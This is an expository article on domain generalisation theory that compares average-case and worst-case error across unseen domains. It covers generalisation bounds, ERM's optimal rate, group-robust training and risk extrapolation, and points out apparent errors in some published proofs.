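# Average-case and worst-case error in domain generalisation, and how bounds on one give bounds on the other

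## Domains, risk and the ways to score error on unseen domains

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a predictor on data from several sources so that it works on a source that supplied no training data. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) describe a learner that has labelled data from several related prediction problems but no labels from the future problem it has to solve. The sources may be hospitals, cameras, regions or single patients. A predictor's error rate usually differs from source to source, so comparing two predictors requires summarising each one's error rates as a single number. Researchers mostly use either the average over sources or the error on the worst source. Which predictor is better can depend on which score is used, and a good deal of theory concerns how much can be inferred about one score from the other.

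### What counts as a domain

iWildCam is a dataset of animal photographs from camera traps, which ecologists leave in the wild to fire when something moves. The task is to name the species, out of 182. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, worked with 243 cameras for training and 48 different cameras for testing. Each camera has its own background, light and angle, and its own mix of passing animals. A network can lower its training error by picking up the rule that a certain clearing usually means deer, and that rule is worthless at a camera pointing somewhere else.

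A domain is one probability distribution over inputs and labels. For a camera, the input x is a photograph, the label y is the species, and the distribution describes the pairs that this camera produces over time. Moving the same camera to another valley changes the domain. For a hospital, x might be a patient's record and y the diagnosis. The 243 cameras are the training domains, and the 48 others serve as unseen domains. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes domain generalisation, where the learner has no access to data from the target domain during training, from domain adaptation, where it does.

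### Loss, domain risk and pooled training

A loss function ℓ scores a single prediction. In classification the usual choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; take the loss to lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. The domain risk of a predictor f on a domain e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) a random example from domain e.

With the 0/1 loss, R_e(f) is an error rate, so R_e(f) = 0.3 means that f gets 30% of camera e's photographs wrong in the long run. We can only estimate this rate from a sample. If the true error is 0.3, the error measured on 100 photographs has a standard deviation of about 0.046, so measured errors of 0.25 or 0.35 would not be unusual.

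Here n is the number of training domains and m is the number of examples from each (notation varies, and several papers swap the two letters). The default training method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training data and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss. Every example counts equally, so a domain with more examples counts for more. If each domain supplies m examples, the pooled loss equals the mean of the n per-domain losses. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) objects to pooling because it ignores which domain each example came from, and so destroys information about how the data change from one domain to the next.

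### An average needs a distribution, a maximum needs a set

An average over domains, unseen ones included, makes sense only if domains have probabilities. The meta-distribution Q supplies them. It is a probability distribution whose draws are themselves domains, and the standard assumption is that the training domains and all future domains are independent draws from it. For the camera traps, Q stands for whatever process leads ecologists to put a camera in one spot and not another. The average objective is then:

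minimise over f the average risk, E[R_e(f)], with e drawn from Q.

The average risk is the chance that f gets a photograph wrong when we draw a camera from Q and then pick one of its photographs at random. This is the same as drawing the photograph from a single mixture of the domains, so ERM is a natural method for minimising average risk. With m examples from every training domain, the pooled loss of a predictor fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate of its average risk.

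Almost nobody can specify Q, as Eastwood and colleagues note, and in practice the n training domains are the only evidence about it. Q also determines how much weight each domain gets. If it samples hospitals uniformly, a village clinic counts as much as a teaching hospital, but if it samples them in proportion to their number of patients, the clinic has almost no weight.

The worst-case objective does without probabilities:

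minimise over f the worst-case risk, max R_e(f), with e ranging over a set 𝓔.

Worst-case error still requires a stated set of domains, and the choices in the literature differ widely. Arjovsky and colleagues take all possible experimental conditions for the system under study, including hypothetical ones such as switching off the Sun. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, split the training data into a handful of known groups and take every possible mixture of them. Although this set is infinite, the maximum loss over it equals the maximum over the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups and cannot exceed the largest of them.

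One dataset shows how much it can matter whether the objective is the pooled average or the worst case. Of its 4,795 training photographs of birds, 56 show waterbirds against a land background. Those 56 carry about 1.2% of the weight in the pooled average. Under the worst-case objective, they matter as much as any other group, and more than all the others combined if they have the highest loss.

Min-max training chooses the predictor whose highest loss over the training domains is lowest. Anyone with labelled data from each training domain can do this. But Eastwood and colleagues point out that nobody can minimise the highest loss over all possible domains from a finite number of training domains without restricting how the domains may differ.

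### Two predictors in opposite order

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a toy example. The paper was motivated by the transfer of medical research from flagship institutions to communities with no access to them, so we can take the domains to be hospitals. Predictor A has error 0.3 at every hospital, while predictor B has error 0 at half of the hospitals and 0.5 at the other half.

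| Predictor | Error at half of the hospitals | Error at the other half | Average risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

B has the lower average error, and A has the lower worst-case error. B makes no errors at half of the hospitals, but its error of 0.5 at the rest is no better than a coin toss, since there are only two classes. Dwork and colleagues use the example to show that standard ERM can pick a predictor with poor worst-case performance.

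Let p be the share of hospitals where B fails. B's average risk is 0.5p, which stays below A's 0.3 until p passes 0.6. B's worst-case risk is 0.5 for any p above 0, however small. If the set excludes the hospitals where B fails, B's worst-case risk drops to 0, and B is the better predictor on both scores. So two people who agree on every error rate can still disagree about which predictor is better, either because they prefer different objectives or because they have different hospitals in mind.

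An average gives little information about how error varies across domains. Dwork and colleagues note that an average error of 0.25 could come from zero error on three quarters of the domains and error 1 on the last quarter. That predictor would have the same average risk as B but twice its worst-case risk. The risk distribution, which is the distribution of R_e(f) when the domain e is drawn from Q, describes this variation in full. For A, the risk is always 0.3; for B, it is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average risk is the mean of this distribution and the worst-case risk is, with a qualification, its upper end. Quantile risk, the level that the domain risk stays under on a stated fraction of domains, is another score computed from the same distribution.

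### Supremum and essential supremum

The qualification concerns domains that have probability zero. On an infinite set a maximum may not exist, because the risks may creep up towards a value that no domain attains. Mathematicians then use the supremum, the smallest number that no domain in the set exceeds. It depends on the set alone. Once there is a meta-distribution, a slightly different quantity becomes available, the essential supremum:

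ess sup R_e(f) = the smallest t such that R_e(f) ≤ t with probability 1, with e drawn from Q.

The essential supremum ignores a set of domains only if the set has probability zero under Q. Suppose every hospital where B fails has closed but is still on the list, so that p = 0. The supremum of B's risk over the list is 0.5, but the essential supremum is 0, because a draw from Q is never a closed hospital. If p is instead one in a million, the essential supremum is 0.5, while the average risk is 0.0000005.

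When domains form a continuum, each single domain may have probability zero, and the supremum of the risk can then exceed the essential supremum. Take images rotated by an angle, with each angle a domain and Q uniform over the circle. If a predictor had error 0.1 at every angle except exactly 90 degrees, where it had error 1, the supremum would be 1 and the essential supremum 0.1. Such an isolated jump in error is artificial. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the two quantities are equal when the risk varies continuously with the domain and Q gives positive probability to every small ball of domains. Under these conditions, domains close to a bad one are almost as bad, and together they have positive probability even if the bad domain itself has probability zero. For a discrete set of domains, the two quantities are equal if every domain has positive probability.

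*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) uses a definition close to both, the supremum over the support of Q. The support is roughly the set of domains around which Q places some probability. This supremum is 0 for B with the closed hospitals and 1 for the needle.

Domains sampled from Q provide no information about domains that Q excludes. A statistical guarantee based on the average error over Q can therefore bound the essential supremum of the error at best. It cannot bound the error on excluded domains without a further assumption, such as continuity.

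### Where the two objectives came from

The average-case objective came first. Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced it in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), where they studied flow cytometry, a technique that measures individual cells in a blood sample. Before a diagnosis, someone has to mark by hand which cells are of the relevant type, for instance lymphocytes. Cells vary from patient to patient, so each patient is a domain. They assumed that patients' distributions are independent draws from a distribution over distributions, or meta-distribution, and defined error as the mean over it. Their predictor also took the new patient's unlabelled cells as an input, which the definition of f as a function of x alone does not cover. With ten patients for training and 25 for testing, the method misclassified 2.29% of test cells, against 2.32%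 for simply pooling the data, so the lasting contribution was the formulation more than the gain in accuracy. The worst-case objective gained ground around 2019. Arjovsky and colleagues worried about classifiers that recognise cows by the grass behind them, and looked for a representation of the data on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on the loss of the worst group, borrowing from distributionally robust optimisation, an older field that minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. Wang, Bai and colleagues, in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026), still define the error to bound as an average over a meta-distribution.

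### Two separate draws

Chance enters domain generalisation twice, and it is easy to run the two together.

The training data consist of n domains drawn at random from Q and m examples drawn at random from each domain, so another draw could have given a different predictor. Theorists write δ for the probability that this draw is so unrepresentative that a guarantee fails, and call 1−δ the confidence, though "sampling confidence" is a clearer name. Once the predictor is fixed, its risk on a new domain drawn from Q is also random. The failure fraction, κ, is the share of future domains on which the guarantee is allowed to fail.

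Suppose a developer has data from ten hospitals, with so many patients in each that the error rates there are known exactly. ERM picks A only if B fails at seven or more of the ten, which has a probability of about 17%. (At six the two predictors tie.) With probability 1 in 1,024, B fails at none of the ten, so its training error is zero and even min-max training picks it. Both outcomes depend on which hospitals happen to be in the training set, and they become rarer with more hospitals. More patients per hospital would not make them rarer, because the error rate at each hospital is already known exactly.

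Once the developer has chosen B, its error at the next hospital drawn is 0.5 with probability one half, whether the training set had ten hospitals or ten thousand. A larger n gives a better estimate of B's risk distribution but doesn't change the distribution itself.

A complete guarantee is therefore nested: with probability at least 1−δ over the training draw, the predictor's risk is at most t on all but a fraction κ of future domains. Dwork and colleagues define successful learning in this form. Li and colleagues instead state a bound that holds with confidence 1−(2δ+κ) over the training draw and the draw of a future domain together, where 2δ is the allowance for the training draw. This confidence is 93% when δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.05. On its own, a joint figure of 93% could mean that every training draw gives a predictor that fails at 7% of future hospitals, or that 7% of training draws give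 a predictor that fails at all of them.

A bound on the average risk involves only δ, because averaging over Q removes the randomness in which domain comes next. A bound on the risk in the next domain also involves κ, and setting κ = 0 gives a bound on the essential supremum. If one predictor is installed at 200 new hospitals, a κ of 0.05 allows the bound to fail at about ten of them. A small δ makes a bad training draw less likely, but such a draw affects all 200 hospitals because they run the same predictor.

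## The case for averaging over a distribution of domains

Supporters of averaging over domains treat an unseen domain as another draw from the distribution that produced the training domains, much as statisticians treat an unseen example. Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2021) built a simple model of domain generalisation on this idea in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*.

### Why the average is convenient

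Averaging requires few new methods, because ordinary training on pooled data is already designed to minimise the average risk, which is the risk on the mixture of all domains.

The average risk is also easy to estimate. The mean error on domains held out of training is an unbiased estimate of it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a mean of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its expectation, then gives an upper bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk is at most the measured mean plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)), where k is the number of held-out domains. For the 48 test cameras of iWildCam and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.18. The bound holds for any predictor, including a deep network, and for any number of photographs per camera, provided that the test cameras are independent draws from Q and were not used in training. Li and colleagues point out that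 one typically cannot get an unbiased estimate of the worst-case risk.

Held-out examples from the training domains can't replace held-out domains, because they overestimate performance on new domains. Li and colleagues used each to choose how strongly to regularise a linear classifier, that is, how much to restrict its weights. On Terra Incognita, another set of camera-trap photographs, accuracy on unseen cameras was 45.4% using held-out domains and 38.8% using held-out examples. On VLCS, a benchmark made from four photograph collections, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy (80.4% and 80.5%, respectively).

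Bounds on the average also do not require a description of how the domains differ. Li and colleagues allow the inputs, the relation between inputs and labels, or both to change from one domain to the next. Much other work assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

Blanchard and colleagues never assumed covariate shift, and their predictor uses unlabelled examples from the new domain, which can help when that assumption fails. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) treats an example and its domain's distribution of inputs as one enlarged input, which turns the task into ordinary supervised learning. Suppose the same blood reading means disease at one hospital and health at another because their machines are calibrated differently. A predictor that uses only the reading must choose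 whichever is more common for that reading, but one that also uses the distribution of the hospital's readings may be able to recognise the calibration. Their learning procedure is consistent, meaning that its error tends to the best possible as the number of training domains, the number of examples in each, and the size of the unlabelled test sample all tend to infinity.

### From training loss to average risk

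A bound has to relate the pooled training loss R̂(f), which we can measure, to the average risk R(f), which we want to know. For a predictor f fixed in advance, the expected value of R̂(f) is R(f). But training picks the predictor with the lowest training loss from a class F, and that loss may be low by chance. The proof therefore has to bound the largest gap between R̂(f) and R(f) over all predictors in F.

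Let T(f) be the mean of the true domain risks over the n training domains, which is the pooled loss we would get from unlimited examples. Then

R(f) − R̂(f) = [R(f) − T(f)] + [T(f) − R̂(f)].

The domain gap, R(f) − T(f), exists because the data include only n of all hospitals. The example gap, T(f) − R̂(f), exists because the data include only m of each hospital's patients. The largest value of the two gaps' sum, R(f) − R̂(f), is at most the sum of their largest values, so Li and colleagues could bound each gap separately.

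For the domain gap, the proof uses a device known as symmetrisation:

1. Imagine a second set of n domains, also drawn from Q. R(f) is the expected mean risk over this second set, so the domain gap compares two random sets of n domains.
2. Pair each imaginary domain with a training domain. Both come from Q, so swapping the members of a pair does not change the distribution of their difference. We may therefore multiply each difference by a random sign σ_j, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half.
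3. Separate the two sets again. Each contributes the same amount, which gives

E[largest R(f) − T(f)] ≤ 2 E[largest (1/n) Σ σ_j R_{e_j}(f)], with "largest" taken over f in F.

The right-hand side is twice a Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of predictors can match pure noise. For N examples the usual definition is

Rad_N = E[largest (1/N) Σ σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)], with the expectation over the random signs.

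The complexity measures how well predictors in F can match random signs, one per example, by having high loss on the pluses and low loss on the minuses. If F contains only one predictor, the signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. If F can fit every labelling of the N examples, some predictor has loss 1 on every plus and loss 0 on every minus, so the complexity is 1/2. The bound includes twice the complexity, which in this case is 1, so the bound is vacuous. Between these extremes, linear classifiers with a limit on the size of their weights typically have a complexity of order 1/√N.

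The complexity term for the domain gap still depends on the true risks R_e(f), which nobody observes. We can replace each domain's risk with the loss on one example drawn from that domain. This can only raise the complexity, because the largest of several averages is at most the average of the largest values. The result is Rad_n, the ordinary complexity on these n examples. The same argument, applied to examples instead of domains, gives 2 Rad_mn for the example gap.

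So far this bounds only the expected gap. To cover the actual draw, Li and colleagues used McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function of independent draws that changes little when one draw changes. Replacing one training domain moves the largest domain gap by at most 1/n, so the gap exceeds its expectation by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ/2. Applying the inequality again, to swap the expected complexity for the one measured on the training data, costs twice as much, which explains the factor 3 in the final bound:

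R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad_mn + 2 Rad_n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

It holds for every f in F at once, with sampling confidence at least 1 − 2δ.

Rademacher complexity depends on everything a model class could fit, including functions that training would never find. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) makes the same split using mutual information, which measures how much information one random quantity contains about another. The part of the expected gap due to domains depends on how much information the trained weights contain about each training domain, and the part due to examples depends on how much they contain about single examples once the domain is known. If the trained weights contain little information about any one hospital, the domain part of the gap is small, even if the model class could have memorised every hospital.

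### Few domains, many examples

If complexity falls as 1/√N, the whole bound falls as 1/√(mn) + 1/√n. The table shows both quantities before constants.

| Domains (n) | Examples per domain (m) | Total examples | 1/√(mn) | 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.0045 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.00045 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.0045 | 0.045 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

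With five domains, a hundred times as much data per domain lowers the sum from about 0.452 to 0.448. Spreading the original 50,000 examples over 500 domains lowers the sum to 0.049. For a fixed number of labelled examples, the bound is lowest when every example comes from a different domain, because the data are then an independent sample from the mixture.

The hospital predictors from the first section show where the 1/√n comes from. Predictor B has error 0.5 at half of the hospitals and none at the rest. With five training hospitals and 10,000 patients in each, its pooled loss has a standard deviation of 0.11, almost all of which comes from which hospitals were sampled. For predictor A, whose error is the same everywhere, the standard deviation is only 0.002. The bound includes the same 1/√n for both because it must hold however error varies between domains.

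With the constants restored, the bound is informative only with many domains. At δ = 0.01, the term 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) alone exceeds 1 when there are fewer than 24 domains. It is 0.31 for the 243 training cameras of iWildCam and falls to 0.1 at about 2,400 domains. With five domains, 2 Rad_n can also reach 1 by itself, because even a linear classifier on four input features can fit every labelling of five points in general position. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding what data to collect than for certifying a particular predictor, which the mean error over held-out domains does better.

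It also gives a reason to prefer simpler predictors when the target is a new domain, because Rad_n is added to the complexity that already matters for new examples from known domains. Li and colleagues found that linear classifiers on six benchmarks always needed stronger regularisation to do best on unseen domains than on seen ones.

### A missing term in the 2024 revision

The preprint by Li and colleagues has since become *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), which took its new title in a 2024 revision. The revision assumes covariate shift and gives a different high-probability bound. With sampling confidence 1 − δ, for every f in F,

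R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad_mn + 2 Rad′_n + 5√(ln(3/δ)/(2mn)),

where Rad′_n averages the complexity over m sets of examples, each with one example per domain. The separate deviation term of order 1/√n has gone.

The new bound cannot be right, because it fails even when F contains only one predictor. If that predictor is chosen before anyone sees the data, both complexities are zero. As m grows without limit, the pooled loss becomes T(f) and the deviation term vanishes, leaving R(f) ≤ T(f) with confidence 1 − δ for every δ, however small. But T(f) is a mean over n sampled domains, and R(f) is its expected value. A random quantity that never falls below its expectation must always equal it, so T(f) would have to equal R(f) for every draw of the training domains.

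Predictor B is a counterexample. Its average risk is 0.25, and with five training hospitals T(f) is 0.1 times the number at which B fails. If B fails at two or fewer, T(f) is at most 0.2 and the inequality is false. This happens with probability exactly one half, however small δ is. The example is compatible with covariate shift, because the hospitals where B fails may see a type of patient that B misdiagnoses half the time.

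The proof has a mistake where it moves from expectations to probabilities. Gouk and colleagues bound the expected value of the largest domain gap, then treat this as a bound on the gap for the actual draw. They leave out the step that applies McDiarmid's inequality at the level of domains. They later apply the inequality to all mn examples as if these were independent, but examples from one randomly drawn domain are independent only when the domain is held fixed.

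The statement in expectation still holds. It bounds the expected largest gap by twice the two complexities, which for a single predictor correctly gives an expected gap of at most zero. The 2022 bound is the one to use for a high-probability guarantee. Wang, Bai and colleagues still restate the faulty version as the existing result, although their own bound includes a deviation term for domains.

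### Why no general method has a better rate than ERM

Let f̂ be the predictor that ERM picks and f* the predictor in F with the lowest average risk. The excess risk of ERM splits into three differences:

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f*)] + [R̂(f*) − R(f*)].

The difference R̂(f̂) − R̂(f*) is at most zero, because f̂ has the lowest training loss in F. The difference R̂(f*) − R(f*) has expected value zero, because f* does not depend on the training data. The bound in expectation covers the remaining gap, R(f̂) − R̂(f̂). So the expected excess risk of ERM is at most of order 1/√(mn) + 1/√n.

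Gouk and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could improve on this rate by studying the minimax excess risk, which is the excess risk of the best possible algorithm on the problem that is hardest for it. Their lower bound for covariate shift is again of order 1/√(mn) + 1/√n. The proof mixes two kinds of hard problem with equal weight. In the first, there is a single domain, so the task is ordinary learning from mn examples. In the second, each domain consists of one example repeated m times, so the learner effectively has only n examples because the copies add no information.

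Dropping the assumption of covariate shift enlarges the set of possible problems, so the hardest one is at least as hard as before. The lower bound therefore still holds. The upper bound of Li and colleagues also holds, so ERM has the best possible rate with or without covariate shift. Gouk and colleagues reach the same conclusion for two narrower families, one in which domains lie close together and one in which they contain the same possible inputs. To beat ERM, a method must either improve the constant or, as Li and colleagues put it, use a class of predictors that provably extrapolates to new domains, which probably means assuming something about how the data arise.

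Gouk and colleagues call the constants in the upper and lower bounds relatively close, but if complexity falls exactly as 1/√N, the guarantee for ERM is about ten times the lower bound. It is about twenty times once we restore a factor of one half that the proof loses when it rewrites the zero–one loss. Since error falls only with the square root of n, a method could in principle match ERM with a small fraction of the domains without contradicting either theorem. The lower bound also concerns the hardest problem in the family, where each domain consists of one example repeated endlessly, which is not much like the data from a camera trap.

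*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, similarly shows that under some conditions, minimising the average training loss over the source domains gives an error rate that is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The learner does not have to know or estimate how far the sources are from the target.

### The number of domains needed with unlimited data

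*Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024) removes the example gap by letting the learner see every training domain completely. In its hard case, all domains share the same s inputs, but the labels are drawn at random for each domain. An input might have label 1 in 60% of domains and label 0 in the rest. The best single classifier gives each input its majority label. Each training domain shows the learner one label per input, so the learner has to estimate the majority labels from a sample of domains, as a poll estimates majority opinion from a sample of respondents.

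For a class able to fit every labelling of the s inputs, and with n at least as large as the VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way), the excess risk of any algorithm on the hardest such problem is at least

c · min{(s − 1)/(nh), √((s − 1)/n)}.

Here c is a constant and h is the guaranteed margin of the majority, so h = 0.2 means a majority of at least 60 to 40. With s = 11 and h = 0.2, an excess risk of 0.05 requires about 1,000 domains, ignoring c. If the majorities can be arbitrarily narrow, the bound becomes c√((s − 1)/n), which again shrinks as 1/√n.

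In Gouk and colleagues' construction, each domain repeats a single example, and the domains agree on the labels. The domains here each contain every input but disagree on the labels. In both constructions, the number of domains limits what the learner can find out, and extra examples from a known domain add no information.

Wang, Wu and Zhang count between three and six domains in each of the seven datasets of DomainBed, a widely used test suite, so 1/√n is at least 0.41. Datasets in the WILDS collection range from 5 domains in Camelyon17 through 323 in iWildCam to 120,084 in the molecular dataset OGB-MolPCBA, for which 1/√n is 0.003. Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute the failure of specialised methods to beat ERM on DomainBed to its small number of domains. The theorem alone can't establish this, because c is unspecified and the hard case need not resemble any of the datasets, but they also ran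 an experiment that supports it.

In ColoredMNIST the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped. Each digit is coloured, and how well colour predicts the label varies by domain. Wang, Wu and Zhang drew the strength of this correlation uniformly for the training domains and tested on a domain where colour carries no information about the label. Colour also carries no information when averaged over the training distribution, so the test domain is the same as the mixture of domains and the test error is the average risk. The flipped labels limit accuracy to 75%. ERM reached 67.0% with 4 training domains, 73.1% with 20 and 74.4% with 192. Its shortfall from the limit shrank about 13-fold between 4 and 192 domains, while a 1/√n rate would give about 7-fold. The theoretical rate is for the hardest problem, so error can fall faster on others. At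 192 domains, ERM was within 0.3 percentage points of the most accurate of six methods, so adding domains had improved its accuracy far more than changing the method would.

### Adding the geometry of domains

In the proof by Li and colleagues, swapping one training domain for another can move the largest domain gap by 1/n even if the two domains are nearly identical. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced this figure with a limit that depends on how different the domains can be. They regard each domain as a point in a space of probability distributions, where the distance between two points is the cost of moving the probability of one distribution until it matches the other. Swapping a domain then moves the gap by at most

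2√2 · √(C − 1) / (n√K).

C measures how unevenly a domain may spread over the inputs compared with the mixture of all domains, and equals 1 if every domain is identical to the mixture. K is a lower bound on the curvature of the space in which the network represents its inputs (a sphere with a smaller radius has higher curvature). The deviation term for domains becomes of order √((C − 1) ln(2/δ)/(nK)). It still falls as 1/√n, and it also shrinks as the domains become more alike.

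For losses between 0 and 1, the new limit is below 1/n only if K is greater than 8(C − 1), so K must exceed 8 when C is 2. Otherwise, the older argument gives the smaller term. The deviation term for examples is also larger, because it falls as 1/√m instead of the 1/√(mn) that Li and colleagues have. With five domains of 10,000 examples, it is 0.01 instead of 0.0045, a small increase compared with 0.45. The bound also requires C to be finite, which restricts how the domains may differ. Wang, Bai and colleagues justify this restriction by saying that unrestricted domain generalisation is infeasible.

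Wang, Bai and colleagues tested the role of curvature by training networks whose representations lay on spheres of adjustable radius. On three image benchmarks, generalisation error was mostly smaller when the radius was smaller. The clearest exception was PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, when photographs were the unseen domain. This is weak evidence that curvature is the cause, because a small sphere also limits what the network can represent. The researchers noticed this limit when they had difficulty training on a single small sphere, and they added more spheres to compensate. Some loss of capacity may remain, and lower capacity tends to shrink the difference between training and test error by itself.

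### Failures that the average hides

Averaging treats errors at different hospitals as interchangeable. A change that lowers the error by 2 percentage points at each of nine hospitals and raises it by 17 points at a tenth counts as progress, because the reductions total 18 points, even though patients at the tenth hospital gain nothing from them. The average can also be low when there are many hospitals like the tenth.

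The usual defence of averaging is that any stronger guarantee needs stronger assumptions. Li and colleagues point out that worst-case guarantees tend to come from causal inference and hold only if the assumed causal structure is right. One analysis they cite assumes unlimited data from every training domain and a particular class of structural equation models, which specify how each variable arises from its causes. Other guarantees assume that each future domain is a blend of known ones.

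Doing without a meta-distribution does not avoid the problem. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, compares a fixed set of training domains with a fixed set of target domains and has to add a term for the distance between them, which no amount of training data reduces. For a loss between 0 and 1, this term alone makes the bound vacuous once the two distances it adds together average 0.35 in total, on a scale where each can reach 0.83. (Zheng's further result, a minimum number of examples per domain, rests on a mistake. The proof assumes that one pooled predictor fits the training domains at least as well as separate predictors fitted to each, and the reverse is true.)

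However, averaging also requires the strong assumption that training and future domains are drawn independently from the same Q. Hospitals that share data for research may well be larger and better equipped than those that later install the predictor. If so, the bound applies to the average over hospitals like those that shared data, not those that will use the predictor, and adding more patients or more hospitals of the same kind won't correct the mismatch.

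The reply is correct about the very worst domain. If a predictor fails at one hospital in a thousand, a sample of 100 hospitals contains no failure about 90% of the time, and the data are then indistinguishable from data where no such hospital exists. But if the predictor fails at one hospital in ten, the chance that 100 held-out hospitals include no failure is only about 1 in 38,000. The held-out domains used to estimate the average can therefore also be used to detect failures this common, assuming only that they are drawn independently from Q.

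## The case for guarding against the worst domain

Supporters of the worst-case objective do not assume that future domains are independent draws from Q. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, want to use data from well-funded research hospitals to build diagnostic tools for rural populations that have little data. A sample of such hospitals, however large, would not include a rural clinic. Diet, environment, genes and the way staff collect specimens can all change how a patient's results relate to the diagnosis, so a tool with a low average error over research hospitals can still fail at a rural clinic.

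Work on causal prediction has the same aim. Arjovsky and colleagues compare a good predictor to a law of physics. The same equations describe both Newton's apple and the planets, which is a reason to expect them to hold in untested conditions. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) look for a predictor that works in every unseen domain, rather than one that minimises the expected risk over domains, which ERM already does.

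### Why the objective needs a restriction

If the set 𝓔 contains every distribution over inputs and labels, the worst-case objective gives no basis for choosing between classifiers, because they all have a worst-case risk of 1. For any classifier, some domain in 𝓔 gives each input a label that the classifier does not predict.

A learner can fail badly in a new domain even if its class contains a predictor that is accurate in every domain. Suppose some predictor in the class is accurate at every hospital, present and future, but all the research hospitals treat only adults. Suppose also that two predictors agree about adults and give opposite diagnoses for every child. At a children's clinic, one has error 0 and the other has error 1, but the learner cannot tell which because both fit the data equally well. Data from a thousand more adult hospitals would not help, but data from one hospital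 that treats children would show which predictor is right. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu point out that a large set of identical populations gives little reason to expect success in a markedly different one.

A worst-case guarantee therefore has to restrict the domains in 𝓔 or settle for a weaker goal.

### Mixtures of known domains

One restriction is to admit only mixtures of the training domains, such as a new hospital where 70% of patients resemble those of one training hospital and 30% resemble those of another. Since the worst mixture is always a single training domain, the task reduces to min-max training. Sagawa and colleagues developed an algorithm for it, group-robust training, in which the domains are groups that the researcher defines in advance. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group g, equal at first, and repeats three steps:

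1. Pick a group g at random, then a random example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η ℓ(f(x), y)), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on this example, with a gradient step proportional to q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so the network learns more from them. If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.8 and η is 1, one example from each raises the second group's weight from 0.5 to 0.65. After ten from each, it would be 0.998 if the losses stayed the same, but in practice the extra weight tends to bring the second group's loss down. An earlier algorithm put its weight on whichever group had the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

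For convex losses, the worst-group loss provably approaches its lowest possible value at a rate of n/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of groups and T the number of steps. Twice as many groups therefore require about four times as many steps for the same bound. The proof does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex.

A large network that fits every training example has zero loss in every group, so it minimises both the average and the maximum, and min-max training has nothing left to improve. To benefit much from the algorithm, Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent a perfect fit, either by stopping early or by penalising large network weights. Because small groups overfit more, they also added C/√m_g to each group's loss, where m_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. This adds 0.13C for a group of 56 examples and 0.02C for a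 group of 3,000.

Weighted ERM cannot always replace group-robust training. If the losses are convex, the min-max solution also minimises the weighted average loss for some fixed set of weights, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

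### Combinations beyond mixtures

A guarantee over mixtures does not cover a domain that is more extreme than any in training. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, enlarged the set by letting some mixture weights go below zero. If each weight can be as low as −λ and the weights still sum to 1, the highest combined risk is

(1 + nλ) · max R_e(f) − λ · Σ R_e(f), with e ranging over the n training domains.

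With two hospitals and λ = 1, a predictor with error 0.3 at both scores 0.3. A predictor with errors of 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.5, which is worse, even though its error is lower at one hospital and the same at the other. The score penalises the difference because error that varies between training domains might rise further in a new one. If the change from one hospital to the next raised the error from 0.1 to 0.3, another change of the same size in the same direction might raise it to 0.5. However, a combination with negative weights can give some inputs a negative probability, and then it does not describe any real domain.

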